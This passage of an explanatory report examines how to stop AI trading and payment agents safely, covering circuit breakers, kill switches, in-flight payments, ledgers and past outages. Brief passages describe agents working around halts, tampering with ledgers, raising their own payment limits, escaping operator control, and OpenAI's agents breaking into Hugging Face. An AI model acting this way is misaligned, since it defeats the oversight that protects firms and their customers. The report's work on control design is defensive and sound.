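Much of the protection came from the algorithm's slow pace, which Citigroup had not meant as a safety control. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. An algorithm that sold everything at once would have left the trader and the other controls far less time to stop the sales. A limit on how fast an AI agent can trade would give similar protection, even against unforeseen faults.

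Citigroup's hard blocks in London applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion per order. They rejected 58 orders and let the other 291 continue. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not installed it in London. A whole-basket limit is also safer for a genuine hedge, because a hedge with only some of its orders blocked no longer matches the risk it was supposed to offset.

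Human approval failed almost completely. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, and the trader dismissed all the soft ones without scrolling down. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Earlier, the trader had checked the basket's size in another field. A price feed was down, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. The warning about the basket's total value also lacked a figure because market data was missing. A safer design would have blocked the order until the data returned, as OpenAI's servers reject requests when their control system fails.

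One of Citigroup's controls, which suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived, had also become weaker over time. In March 2020 staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. During the incident the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days later. Researchers who oppose automatic loosening of limits on AI agents would allow a person to loosen them, but Citigroup's experience suggests that such a change also needs an expiry date.

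The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its stand-ins did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the stand-ins 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders.

An earlier failure at the same firm is closer to what might happen if someone stopped an AI agent halfway through a trade. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected buy order, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares of it in time for the closing auction. They did not notice the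 rejected sell order until the auction was over.

The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. This happened because the monitoring system did not show that the two orders belonged together. The exchange's limit and the purchase that staff sent back had both worked as intended. A firm needs a record of which orders depend on each other before it can safely stop an agent or restart part of its work.

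### The five-second pause of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program kept sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose. The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, according to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

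At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Such pauses are meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the futures rose 6.4%.

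The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with bringing back buyers and leading to the recovery. CME has an interest in praising its own system, but the regulators reached a similar conclusion. In a passage of their report reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), they wrote that a pause can give time for traders to reassess and for "algorithms to reset their parameters". A single event cannot rule out that prices would have recovered anyway. The timing is still good evidence that the pause helped, since the recovery began within seconds and the market had run short of buyers without any news that would justify so large a fall.

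Halting one market can leave problems in connected markets unresolved. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The industry association FIA reports that in the futures market, the gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

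The five-second pause also did not stop the program that had set off the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. It did little further damage because buyers had returned. A pause in trading can help when a program's orders are too large for the market at that moment, but an AI agent that misunderstands its task would resume the same mistake when the pause ended.

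### China's circuit breaker and the pull of a known limit

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on the first day, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, when trading resumed at 9:57 am and the index fell to the second level three minutes later. The authorities abandoned the circuit breaker from 8 January.

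*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Their failure fits Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 argument that traders bring their trades forward if they fear a halt will trap them. When many of them want to sell, this pushes the price towards the level that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

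*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare markets with and without trading halts. Investors cannot trade during a halt, so they must hold the same shares whatever news arrives. This makes shares less attractive as a halt approaches, so some investors sell, and the price has to drop until others are willing to buy. The lower price is closer to the limit that triggers the halt, which makes other investors more eager to sell. In the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices and makes them more volatile near the limit, but whether it leaves investors better or worse off overall depends on the circumstances.

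The researchers then looked for this pattern in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading volume rose. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility also rose faster the closer the market came to the limit. These results fit the model, but falling markets are often volatile without any limit nearby. The acceleration is stronger evidence, because a general panic would not necessarily speed up near the particular price where the exchange has set its limit.

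Data from China's market collapse provide more direct support. China also limits how far each stock can move in a day, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines stocks that hit their upper limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. These stocks were rising while the market fell, so general panic selling does not easily explain the result. But the sample was small, and stocks that rise during a collapse may be unusual in other ways.

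The evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether traders rush to sell before a halt. US share trading halted four times in ten days, after only one market-wide halt from 1988 to the end of 2019. On 16 March the index fell 7%, enough to trigger a halt, one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. On 9 and 12 March it took about four and six minutes. Traders had little time on those three days to rush to sell shares before the halt, although futures had already reached their own 5% limits overnight. The market took longer to reach the limit only on 18 March, when it slid for about two hours.

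*The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines nine halts in six countries that month and reports that trading volume fell and markets grew steadier around most of them. A strong magnet effect should have increased trading as a halt approached, so the effect seems to depend on the market and the design of the limit.

The distance between the limits may explain part of the difference. After China's first halt, traders knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day. None of the four US declines reached the second limit, which was six points below the first and would have triggered only another 15-minute halt.

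The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the US exchanges, concluded that the March 2020 halts seemed to have calmed the market "without causing harm". The exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. Hui Chen of MIT, one of the critics, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the halts, and thinks it would probably have managed without them. Both could be right, because a halt can be harmless and still unnecessary. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts, so the harm from a false alarm is as hard to measure in markets as it is for AI agents.

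Chen recommends setting wider limits in more volatile markets and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly calculates that a halt triggered by volatility would have a weaker pull than one triggered by a particular price. Either change would make the trigger harder for traders to anticipate, but firms with trades in progress have good reason to want a rule they can plan around.

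The exchanges also improved how markets reopen. Since October 2020, futures on the S&P 500 and other leading indices have resumed trading five minutes before shares after a halt, to give traders some guide to prices. The working group also wanted important firms to test every year that they can receive a halt message and send orders afterwards. A firm that runs trading agents could include the agents in these tests, because an agent that does not recognize a halt may keep resending its orders or treat the missing prices as an error to work around.

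### Market-wide stops for AI agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. If agents respond in similar ways to the same events, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis. Each firm might be able to control its own agent, but no one might be able to contain the combined effect.

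Breeden suggested using simulations to explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee had already criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

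Breeden also doubted that firms could realistically have a person approve everything their agents do. The Citigroup case supports her. The system issued hundreds of warnings and the final screen showed the correct total, but the trader, who had the authority to cancel, still approved the sale. People may do better if they approve only a few exceptional trades and see one clear figure for each. Hard limits would have to control the other trades.

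The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work on 4 June. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, where researchers can compare them with simpler rule-based programs. A BIS project poster lists further aims, including finding out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify shocks, and which interventions change their behaviour. The project was still running when the BIS described it in June, and the description contained no results. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI.

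Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that AI agents will herd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic studies of herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their own private information instead of following market trends, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But if many firms use the same model and give it the same news, their agents may reach the same conclusion without copying each other. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, who compare different kinds of AI, call the design of the agents a "first-order determinant of financial stability". Results from simulating one kind may therefore reveal little about another.

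Shutting down agents could also be more dangerous when many of them run on the same model. Suppose agents running on one model place 40% of the buy orders in a market. If the model's developer or a government shuts it down, those orders all disappear at once, perhaps while prices are already falling. Regulators warned in their report on the 2010 crash that a market can usually cope when one participant withdraws, but may run out of buyers when many withdraw at the same time. The US government's order in June 2026 showed that every customer can lose access to a model within hours, including firms whose own agents have done nothing wrong.

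A circuit breaker avoids part of this problem by stopping buyers and sellers together. If an authority had to withdraw a widely used trading model, it could briefly pause the affected markets while firms switched to their fallbacks, then reopen them with an auction. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend a short pause and a coordinated reopening for fast markets in general. Withdrawing a model this way works only if the firms have fallbacks ready, and those fallbacks should not all run on the same replacement model.

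Stopping only the agents that use a faulty model would be less disruptive, but it would require knowing which orders came from them. Article 12 requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm, but not to identify the company that supplied the underlying model. Without a record of suppliers, officials might have to stop every AI agent, or the whole market, to be sure of stopping the faulty ones.

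In a paper published by the ECB (2026), the economist Tobias Adrian warns that AI could bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective. Such a market may have no central exchange to declare a halt, and a firm that stops its agent may not find a buyer for the agent's holdings.

If firms expect a model to be suspended once market losses reach a known level, they may sell before then, for the same reason that investors sell ahead of a trading halt. Nobody has yet shown this with AI agents. The risk would be smaller if firms knew they could still close their positions after the agents stopped.

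Stopping an agent partway through a series of trades can expose a firm to losses, which is a good reason to separate stopping the agent from stopping all the trading it was responsible for. Suppose an agent holds $100 million of shares and has sold futures to protect them against a fall. It starts to close both positions, buying back the futures first. If a kill switch stops it before it sells the shares, they are left unprotected, and a 4% fall in the market costs the firm $4 million. Cancelling the unexecuted orders would satisfy Article 12 but would not prevent this loss.

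If the firm suspects a minor fault, it could restrict the agent to trades that reduce its overall risk and have a separate program check each one. The program has to assess related positions together, since buying back the futures in the example reduces one position but increases the total risk. If the firm no longer trusts the agent at all, it should revoke the agent's access and have a trader or a simple program take over the positions. Whoever takes over needs an up-to-date list of holdings, hedges and unexecuted orders, and authority to trade immediately. Knight's staff could see the total growing in their account but could not quickly work out where the positions had come from.

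## What can go wrong when an agent is stopped in the middle of payments

A finance clerk who takes over a payment run from a stopped agent often cannot get the money back, and at first may not know which payments went through. A trader in the same position can usually sell what the agent bought, though at a poor price. Much of the damage from a sudden stop during a payment run comes from in-flight payments, which someone has instructed but whose final outcome the sender does not yet know.

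### From instruction to finality

A payment starts when the payer or the payer's agent instructs a bank to send money to someone. In authorisation, the bank checks that the payer has consented and has enough money, then sets the sum aside. In clearing, the payer's and recipient's banks exchange the details and work out who owes what. In settlement, the money moves between the banks. Finality is the point after which the payer can no longer revoke the payment.

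A payment can become irrevocable earlier than this sequence suggests. Under EU and British law, a payer generally cannot revoke a transfer once the bank has received the order, even if the payee gets the money a day later. If the payer has set a later date for the transfer, it can revoke the order until the end of the business day before that date. A firm can therefore lose the right to cancel a payment well before it learns whether the payment worked.

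| | Card payment | Ordinary bank transfer | Instant euro transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it moves | The shop gets approval in seconds; clearing and settlement follow later | Often in batches, at set times | One at a time, at any hour |
| Time limit | Set by the card network | In the UK, usually the end of the next business day | 10 seconds |
| Can the payer stop it? | The shop can cancel before clearing; later the payer needs a refund or a successful dispute | Only before the bank receives it, or before an agreed date | In practice, no |

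For instant transfers in euros, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the payer's bank to check the funds, debit or reserve the amount, and send the payment on immediately. The payee's bank must make the money available and confirm this within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state. It must also tell the payer whether the money arrived. Most euro-area banks have had to let customers send such payments since 9 October 2025.

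The payer of an instant transfer should therefore have to wait only about 10 seconds to learn whether it went through. But if the payee's bank credited the money and its confirmation got lost, the payer's account would apparently still return to its earlier state, and the two banks would have to sort out the difference. A firm that sees its money return should still check whether the payee was credited before paying again.

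With ordinary transfers, it can take longer to find out whether a payment went through. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that British rules usually require the money to reach the payee's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. If an agent is stopped on a Friday afternoon, its payments could therefore remain unresolved until Monday evening.

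Businesses often send their bank many payment orders in one package. If the package contains instant transfers, the bank must start unpacking it immediately and send each payment as it is unpacked. Stopping the agent after it has handed over the package does not stop these payments, so the firm has to contact the bank quickly. If the bank does the unpacking, the law treats it as receiving each order only when that order is unpacked. The firm could therefore arguably still revoke the orders left in the package.

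Card payments are the easiest to recover. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade body, notes that the big card networks have added protections beyond what the law requires, including zero liability for unauthorised payments and extra chargeback rights, which let a cardholder dispute a payment and recover the money. The association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems without such protections, including ones based on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency). Its members issue cards, so they have an interest in this argument, but the payment route does affect how much a firm can recover after stopping an agent. The association also warns that American consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, because the legal limits on liability may not apply once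 someone has handed over a card or login.

### What a sudden stop leaves behind

If someone stops an agent after it sends a payment instruction but before the bank replies, the reply may go to the agent's own inbox, where nobody reads it. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

A restarted agent can make the opposite mistake and pay an invoice twice. If it last saved its list of unpaid invoices at noon and was stopped at 12:10, the list will still include the invoices it paid in those ten minutes. Ordinary software can also post transactions twice. In June 2017 the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended its online and cash-machine services in response to an internal processing error that had duplicated some customers' transactions from several weeks earlier.

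Many tasks combine a payment with another step, and an agent can be stopped between the two. An agent that arranges travel may charge a customer's card and be stopped before it books the flight, so the customer has paid for nothing. If it books first and is stopped before paying, the airline may cancel the seat. A less visible error occurs in accounting when an agent pays an invoice but is stopped before marking it as paid, and next month's run pays it again.

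Payment deadlines still apply while an agent is stopped. The legal time limits on banks start only when a bank receives an order, so they don't help a firm whose agent stopped before sending the wages. Paying a supplier a day late may not matter much, but missing a tax or margin payment can lead to a penalty or the forced sale of a position. Instant transfers make it easier to catch up because they work at night and at weekends, if someone other than the agent has the authority to send them.

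A stop can also leave cash in the wrong place. An agent might move €3 million out of a payroll account at noon to earn interest and plan to return it at three. If it stops at one, the company has plenty of money but cannot pay its staff. The effect can spread between banks because each relies partly on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones. Milder responses can cause some of the same problems. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns that waiting for human approval may raise liquidity risk and make hedges less effective.

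Some agents check payments for fraud or sanctions instead of sending them. If an operator stops such an agent and the payment system carries on, payments go out unchecked. If the system refuses every payment until the checks return, stopping one suspect agent halts the whole business. The firm should choose between these designs before it has to stop an agent.

European banks have already had trouble with automatic refusals. They used to screen each transfer for people under sanctions, and this flagged a very high number of payments, most of them legitimate. Staff could not clear a flagged instant transfer within seconds, so the banks rejected it. The EU responded by telling banks to check their own customers against its asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and to stop screening each instant transfer for that purpose. A firm with a payment agent could similarly vet suppliers' bank details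 before a run starts, so that fewer payments would need a last-second decision.

Other agents may keep calling the one that has stopped. If 200 of them each retry once a second for ten minutes, they make 120,000 requests, and a service that queues those requests may fail under the load when it restarts. Callers are usually set to wait longer after each failure and to give up after a set number of attempts. It also helps if the stopped service returns a message saying that it was stopped on purpose, because an agent that sees only an error may look for another way to pay.

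Revoking an agent's credentials can stop the repair team from fixing interrupted payments. If a firm has only one key for its bank connection and withdraws it, nobody can use that connection to check open payments or cancel a transfer scheduled for the next morning. A firm can easily avoid this by giving the agent a key that can send payments and the repair team a separate key that can check their status and cancel them.

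All these losses count toward *C*, the cost of a needless stop. But a firm can reduce many of them by preparing before an alarm goes off.

### A run that stops after 430 payments

Suppose an agent has to pay 1,000 suppliers €2,000 each, and a monitor stops it after it has sent 430 payments, leaving 570 unsent. The bank has confirmed 400 of the 430. Of the other 30, 25 went through and five failed, but nobody at the firm knows this yet.

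| What staff do next | Paid twice | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole list again | 425 suppliers, €850,000 | None |
| Resend the 30 and send the other 570 | 25 suppliers, €50,000 | None |
| Assume the 30 went through and send the 570 | None | 5 suppliers, €10,000 |
| Find out about the 30, then send 575 | None | None |

The firm pays €50,000 twice even if staff take care to resend only the 30 payments that have no confirmation. Honest suppliers will usually return the money or deduct it from the next invoice, so the final loss may be much smaller. But the firm has to write to 25 companies to recover it, and is short of cash in the meantime.

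A unique identifier for each payment request prevents most of this. The firm assigns the identifier before the first attempt and reuses it for every later attempt. If the bank's system recognises the identifier, it returns the original result instead of paying again. Staff could then resend all 30 payments, and only the five that failed would go out.

This works only if the bank checks for repeated references and keeps them long enough. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the firm restarts the agent after a weekend, the bank can no longer recognize a repeated payment. The reference must also come from the invoice rather than the payment attempt. Davidovic and Tourpe stress that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs. A restarted agent that plans the run again might combine two invoices or write a new reference, and the bank would treat the request as a new payment.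 An ordinary program should therefore create the references and refuse any request that reuses one with a different amount or payee.

The firm also needs a ledger outside the agent, one that the agent cannot edit and that survives when the agent's process ends. The program that passes instructions to the bank should write "sending" in the ledger before it sends a payment, and "confirmed" or "failed" when the answer comes. If it wrote the entry only after sending, a stop between the two steps would leave a payment with no record. With this ledger, staff can see within seconds that 400 payments are confirmed, 30 are open and 570 have not started. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) calls for complete, tamper-evident records made at the point where agents act. JPMorganChase wants them for audits and investigations, which this ledger would support in addition to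 the restart.

Identifiers and ledgers cannot finish a half-done task, so the firm also needs compensating transactions, which offset an earlier step instead of erasing it. If the agent has charged a card but not booked the flight, a compensating transaction refunds the customer. The designer has to choose one for each step in advance and mark the steps that have none. It makes sense to put those steps last, so that an agent books a refundable room before it makes a payment nobody can recover. A compensating transaction can also fail or arrive days late, so it needs its own reference and ledger entry.

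### Finish nothing new, settle what is open

These tools make a gentler kind of stop possible, in which the firm starts no new payments and resolves those already under way. In the example it would go roughly like this:

1. The program between the agent and the bank refuses new payments, which holds back the 570.
2. The operator suspends the agent.
3. A separate program, with a key that can only read, asks the bank about the 30 open payments.
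4. Staff or a simple program complete or reverse any half-finished tasks.
5. The fallback sends the five failed payments and the 570, using the original references.

The agent takes no part after the second step, because the firm no longer trusts it. The third step could take less than a minute for instant transfers. For ordinary transfers it may take until the next business day. The firm could send the 570 in the meantime, since there is no doubt about those. The restart condition should require a known outcome for every in-flight payment, as well as any repairs the agent needs.

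An even simpler precaution is to hold each payment in the firm's own queue before it goes to the bank. Suppose the agent issues ten payments a minute and the queue holds each for an hour. If the firm stops the agent after 43 minutes, all 430 payments will still be in the queue, and staff can cancel any of them without asking the bank. Every supplier gets paid an hour later, which few would notice. The queue doesn't work for payments that have to arrive within seconds, such as a customer's purchase in a shop.

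### Choosing among the responses

| Response | What happens to the 570 unsent payments | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower value limits | They go out if they are under the limit | The danger is an unusually large payment |
| Hold for approval | They wait for a person | Few payments need a decision |
| Delay | They go out later unless somebody objects | A check needs minutes or hours |
| Switch to a fallback | A person or simpler program sends them | The agent is at fault and the invoices are sound |
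| Full stop | Nobody sends them until a restart | Every further payment may do harm |

None of these resolves the 30 open payments, so the firm needs the separate check whichever it chooses.

Lower limits are easy to get wrong. A limit of €5,000 per payment would have let every €2,000 duplicate through, whereas a daily limit of €500,000 would have stopped the run after 250 payments. EU banks must let any customer who asks set a limit on instant transfers, per payment or per day, and must refuse payments above it. This control is useful because the bank enforces it from outside the agent, but customers must be able to change it at any time before they place an order. An agent with full access to the account could therefore raise the limit, so the firm should let only a person change it.

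At two minutes each, one person would need 19 hours to approve 570 payments, which for most purposes is the same as stopping them all. It makes more sense to hold only unusual payments for approval, such as those to a supplier whose bank details changed last week, and let the fallback send the rest. The fallback must work from the ledger and use the same references, or switching to it will create the duplicate payments that the stop was supposed to avoid.

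An immediate full stop is still right when the agent is sending money to a thief. Suppose somebody has planted false bank details in the supplier file, and the agent is paying ten false accounts a minute, losing the firm €20,000 a minute. After two and a half minutes, the theft exceeds the €50,000 that careless resending would have cost, and a thief will not send the money back. The operator should immediately cut off the agent's ability to pay and sort out the honest suppliers afterwards. The operator should not tell the agent to settle open payments, because those may be going to the thief too. Someone should ask the bank to stop or recall them.

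JPMorganChase gives a rough way to tell which agents need to be stopped this quickly. It wants the strictest controls on agents that read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and can act on outside systems. An agent that opens suppliers' emails and pays their invoices meets all three conditions. A full stop is also right if the agent has tampered with the ledger or the bank connection, since staff could no longer trust the list of open payments. In either case, the repair team should keep its own way to read payment records, provided the attacker cannot reach it.

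### Legal powers to delay a suspicious payment

A firm can hold back its own payments whenever it likes, but once an order reaches the bank, the bank needs a legal reason to delay it. Since 30 October 2024, British payment firms have been allowed to delay certain payments if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and need more time to make enquiries, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). They must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after the order. The delay can then last up to a further 72 hours, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains.

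Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes that a payment firm may delay a payment only for as long as necessary, must follow rules on telling the payer, and carries liability. A bank therefore has some reason not to hold payments on a weak suspicion.

The rule would let the bank hold a payment if a fraudster's false invoice has tricked the agent, because a third party has been dishonest. If the agent has misread a decimal point, there is no fraud and the power does not apply, so the firm would have to catch the error before it sent the order.

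In early December 2026 the EU was close to adopting broader rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that a final parliamentary vote was planned for 14 December, though the main fraud rules would not apply until late 2028 at the earliest. Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR* says the new Payment Services Regulation would require payment firms to be able to delay suspicious transactions and block payment instruments, and would let customers set their own limits. According to the software vendor Finologee, the payee's bank could also withhold the money and return it if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. A firm might then recover a payment that its own bank had already sent, but only if the payee had not yet withdrawn the money.

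Negotiators paid some attention to false alarms. In a 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU, the member state chairing the talks proposed that monitoring should at first lead only to a suspension, with a final decision after further assessment. Firms could handle their agents' suspicious payments the same way.

### Visa Europe, June 2018

Two well-documented failures show what partial stops and protective software can do to live payments. Neither involved an AI agent.

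In 2018 Visa processed its European card payments at two UK data centres that ran simultaneously, each able to carry the full load. On Friday 1 June a network switch at the main site partly failed, and the backup switch did not take over. According to Visa's explanation to Parliament, quoted in Tech Monitor's *Visa outage* (2018), the faulty system kept trying to synchronise messages with the second site, creating a backlog there and slowing that site too.

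Staff learned of the fault at 2:35 pm and took until about 7:10 pm to fully deactivate the failing system, according to Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause* (2018). About 35% of payments failed during two peaks, at 3:05–3:15 pm and 5:40–6:30 pm, and about 7% at other times. In all, 5.2 million of 51.2 million payments failed. Service was back to normal at 12:45 am.

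The case supports stopping a failing component quickly and completely. Visa had a working fallback with enough capacity, but the partly failed switch kept sending messages for more than four and a half hours, which did more harm than an outright failure would have. Visa told Parliament that it had lacked software to detect and shut down such a switch automatically, and that it was developing ways to isolate a failing component faster. An operator who ends an AI agent's main process but leaves its helper programs calling other systems could create the same kind of backlog.

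British cardholders attempted 27.6 million payments during Visa's outage, and 2.4 million of them failed, FinanceFeeds' *Visa hires external party to conduct review of latest system failure* (2018) reports. About half of those went through on a second attempt, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Visa's UK Network Outage*. Retrying therefore made sense for people at a till, who could usually see whether the first attempt had worked. A program that had neither an identifier for the payment nor a clear reply would have risked paying twice if it retried.

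The Bank of England (2019) later used its legal powers to direct Visa Europe to carry out every recommendation of an independent review and to appoint the accountancy firm PwC to check its progress. The Bank stressed that this was not enforcement and did not imply that Visa had broken a rule.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

A faulty CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 crashed Windows computers the software was meant to protect. According to Finextra's *Banks and payments hit by global Microsoft outage*, banks including Lloyds in Britain and Capitec in South Africa reported problems, and shops and pubs including Waitrose and Wetherspoons had trouble taking cards.

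The central payment systems did better than the businesses connected to them. Australian Payments Plus, which runs Australia's three main domestic systems, reported in *CrowdStrike issue* (2024) that all three were operating normally, apart from brief faults in a service for looking up payees. Some card issuers that used Windows may have had problems, so some customers could not pay. The Australian Banking Association's *Current Technical Outage* (2024) called the effect on banks and payments "relatively minor". Both organisations made these statements on the day of the outage and had reason to reassure the public. But the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, a review based on talks with firms, similarly found "minimal consumer harm".

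Repair was slow because the crash had disabled the machines that needed the fix. CrowdStrike had a fix within days, but in most cases somebody had to reset each computer or terminal by hand, according to the Australian Retailers Association's *Information for Australian retailers impacted by CrowdStrike* (2024). Revoking the key that the repair team needs would hinder repair in a similar way.

The FCA advises firms to test updates and consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. It also noted that some firms were considering equipment with different operating systems. The same precautions suit a kill switch for agents, which is also powerful software with access to everything it protects. A firm could apply a new trigger level to 5% of its payment agents for a day before applying it to the rest, so that a bad rule would interrupt only a twentieth of the work.

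### The IMF note on agents and payments

Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing agentic payments into three layers. In the top layer, agents interpret what the user wants, search and make plans. In the middle layer, fixed rules determine whether a proposed payment may go ahead. The bottom layer settles the payment without reinterpreting anything. Only the top layer should depend on a model whose output can vary.

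The middle layer is the natural place to stop an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of the standards the note describes, requires a digitally signed mandate that sets out who may pay and within what limits. If the firm withdraws the mandate, the rules should reject the agent's next request, while payments that have already passed can settle normally. That comes close to "finish nothing new, settle what is open", though the firm would still have to find out which payments had settled.

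Davidovic and Tourpe see a strong case for kill switches that act before a payment is final, but they also say such a switch could become a single point of failure, give attackers another target, or set off other switches. For example, suppose one company's agent is stopped before it pays the company's suppliers. The suppliers' agents run short of money and behave oddly, so their monitors stop them too, and the suppliers' own creditors are not paid either.

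The note therefore recommends spreading control over several points, responding in steps, keeping the effects local, and making clear who has authority. Trading is only a partial model because its kill switches rely on regulated firms and central control, while a payment agent may work across several companies' systems. Davidovic and Tourpe share Breeden's doubts about human approval, especially when failures come quickly or in clusters.

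The note is a conceptual framework with almost no data on failures, since adoption was still limited in April 2026. It is most useful for deciding where to put controls. Davidovic and Tourpe generally keep agents out of the settlement layer, but one of their examples has an agent validating a compliance check there. They accept that limited functions such as automated reconciliation could work at that level, with some loss of legal certainty. After a stop, a simple program with fixed rules seems better than an agent for reconciliation, because staff need to be sure of the answer.

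### Payment access as a stop on agents

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton goes further and suggests using the payment system itself to control agents. Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and wrote the post for its staff blog, which does not speak for the Bank. Denton argues that an agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, with no single off switch. But if it needs money to buy computing power or hire people, it probably has to go through a bank, a card network or a large payment company. These companies are few, can see transactions, and are already required by law to block some.

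Withdrawing an agent's access to payments could then work as a "kill switch". Denton also lists milder measures:

- registering wallets that agents control
- restricting what agents may buy, or capping how much they spend
- flagging unusual payments for review
- preparing powers to refuse service to agents in high-risk situations

People would keep their present freedom over their own money, and regulators could relax the rules for agents if the fears proved exaggerated.

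One objection Denton raises is that an agent could use cryptocurrency outside the regulated system. He replies that it would still need ordinary money for most purchases, so the exchanges that convert between the two could act as the checkpoint. This reply is fair for an agent trying to hire staff or rent an office, but weaker for one trying to buy only computing power, if some seller will take cryptocurrency directly.

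It is also unclear who should hold the power. Denton considers the central bank, consumer regulators, industry standards and a new authority, without choosing one. Legal responsibility is unsettled too, because an agent's payment may look exactly like its user's. Denton mentions a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A payment company would probably have seen an ordinary grocery order. Registering agents helps only if people declare them, and people with bad intentions have the least reason to do so.

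Another objection is that a dangerous agent may not need money. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 using computers that OpenAI was already paying for, so cutting off payments would not have stopped them. This weakens Denton's argument that without financial access, AI systems "cannot act at a meaningful scale". The proposal suits agents that trade, buy things or make payments, and those that have left their operator's control and must fund themselves.

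Withdrawing access would also leave payments unfinished, possibly for thousands of businesses at once if the order covered every agent built on one model. An authority with this power could avoid much of the damage by first blocking only new payments, while letting operators read their records, receive refunds and settle open payments. It would need a separate, faster procedure for agents that were stealing.

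## What surveys and interviews show about banks' readiness

Banks run many of the processes that a sudden stop would disrupt, but they publish little about how they would stop an AI agent. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which staff describe their own institutions and from anonymous sources in news reports. The survey cited for the most striking claim, that 72% of US banks lack both kill switches and a way to report AI failures, did not find this.

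### The 72% figure

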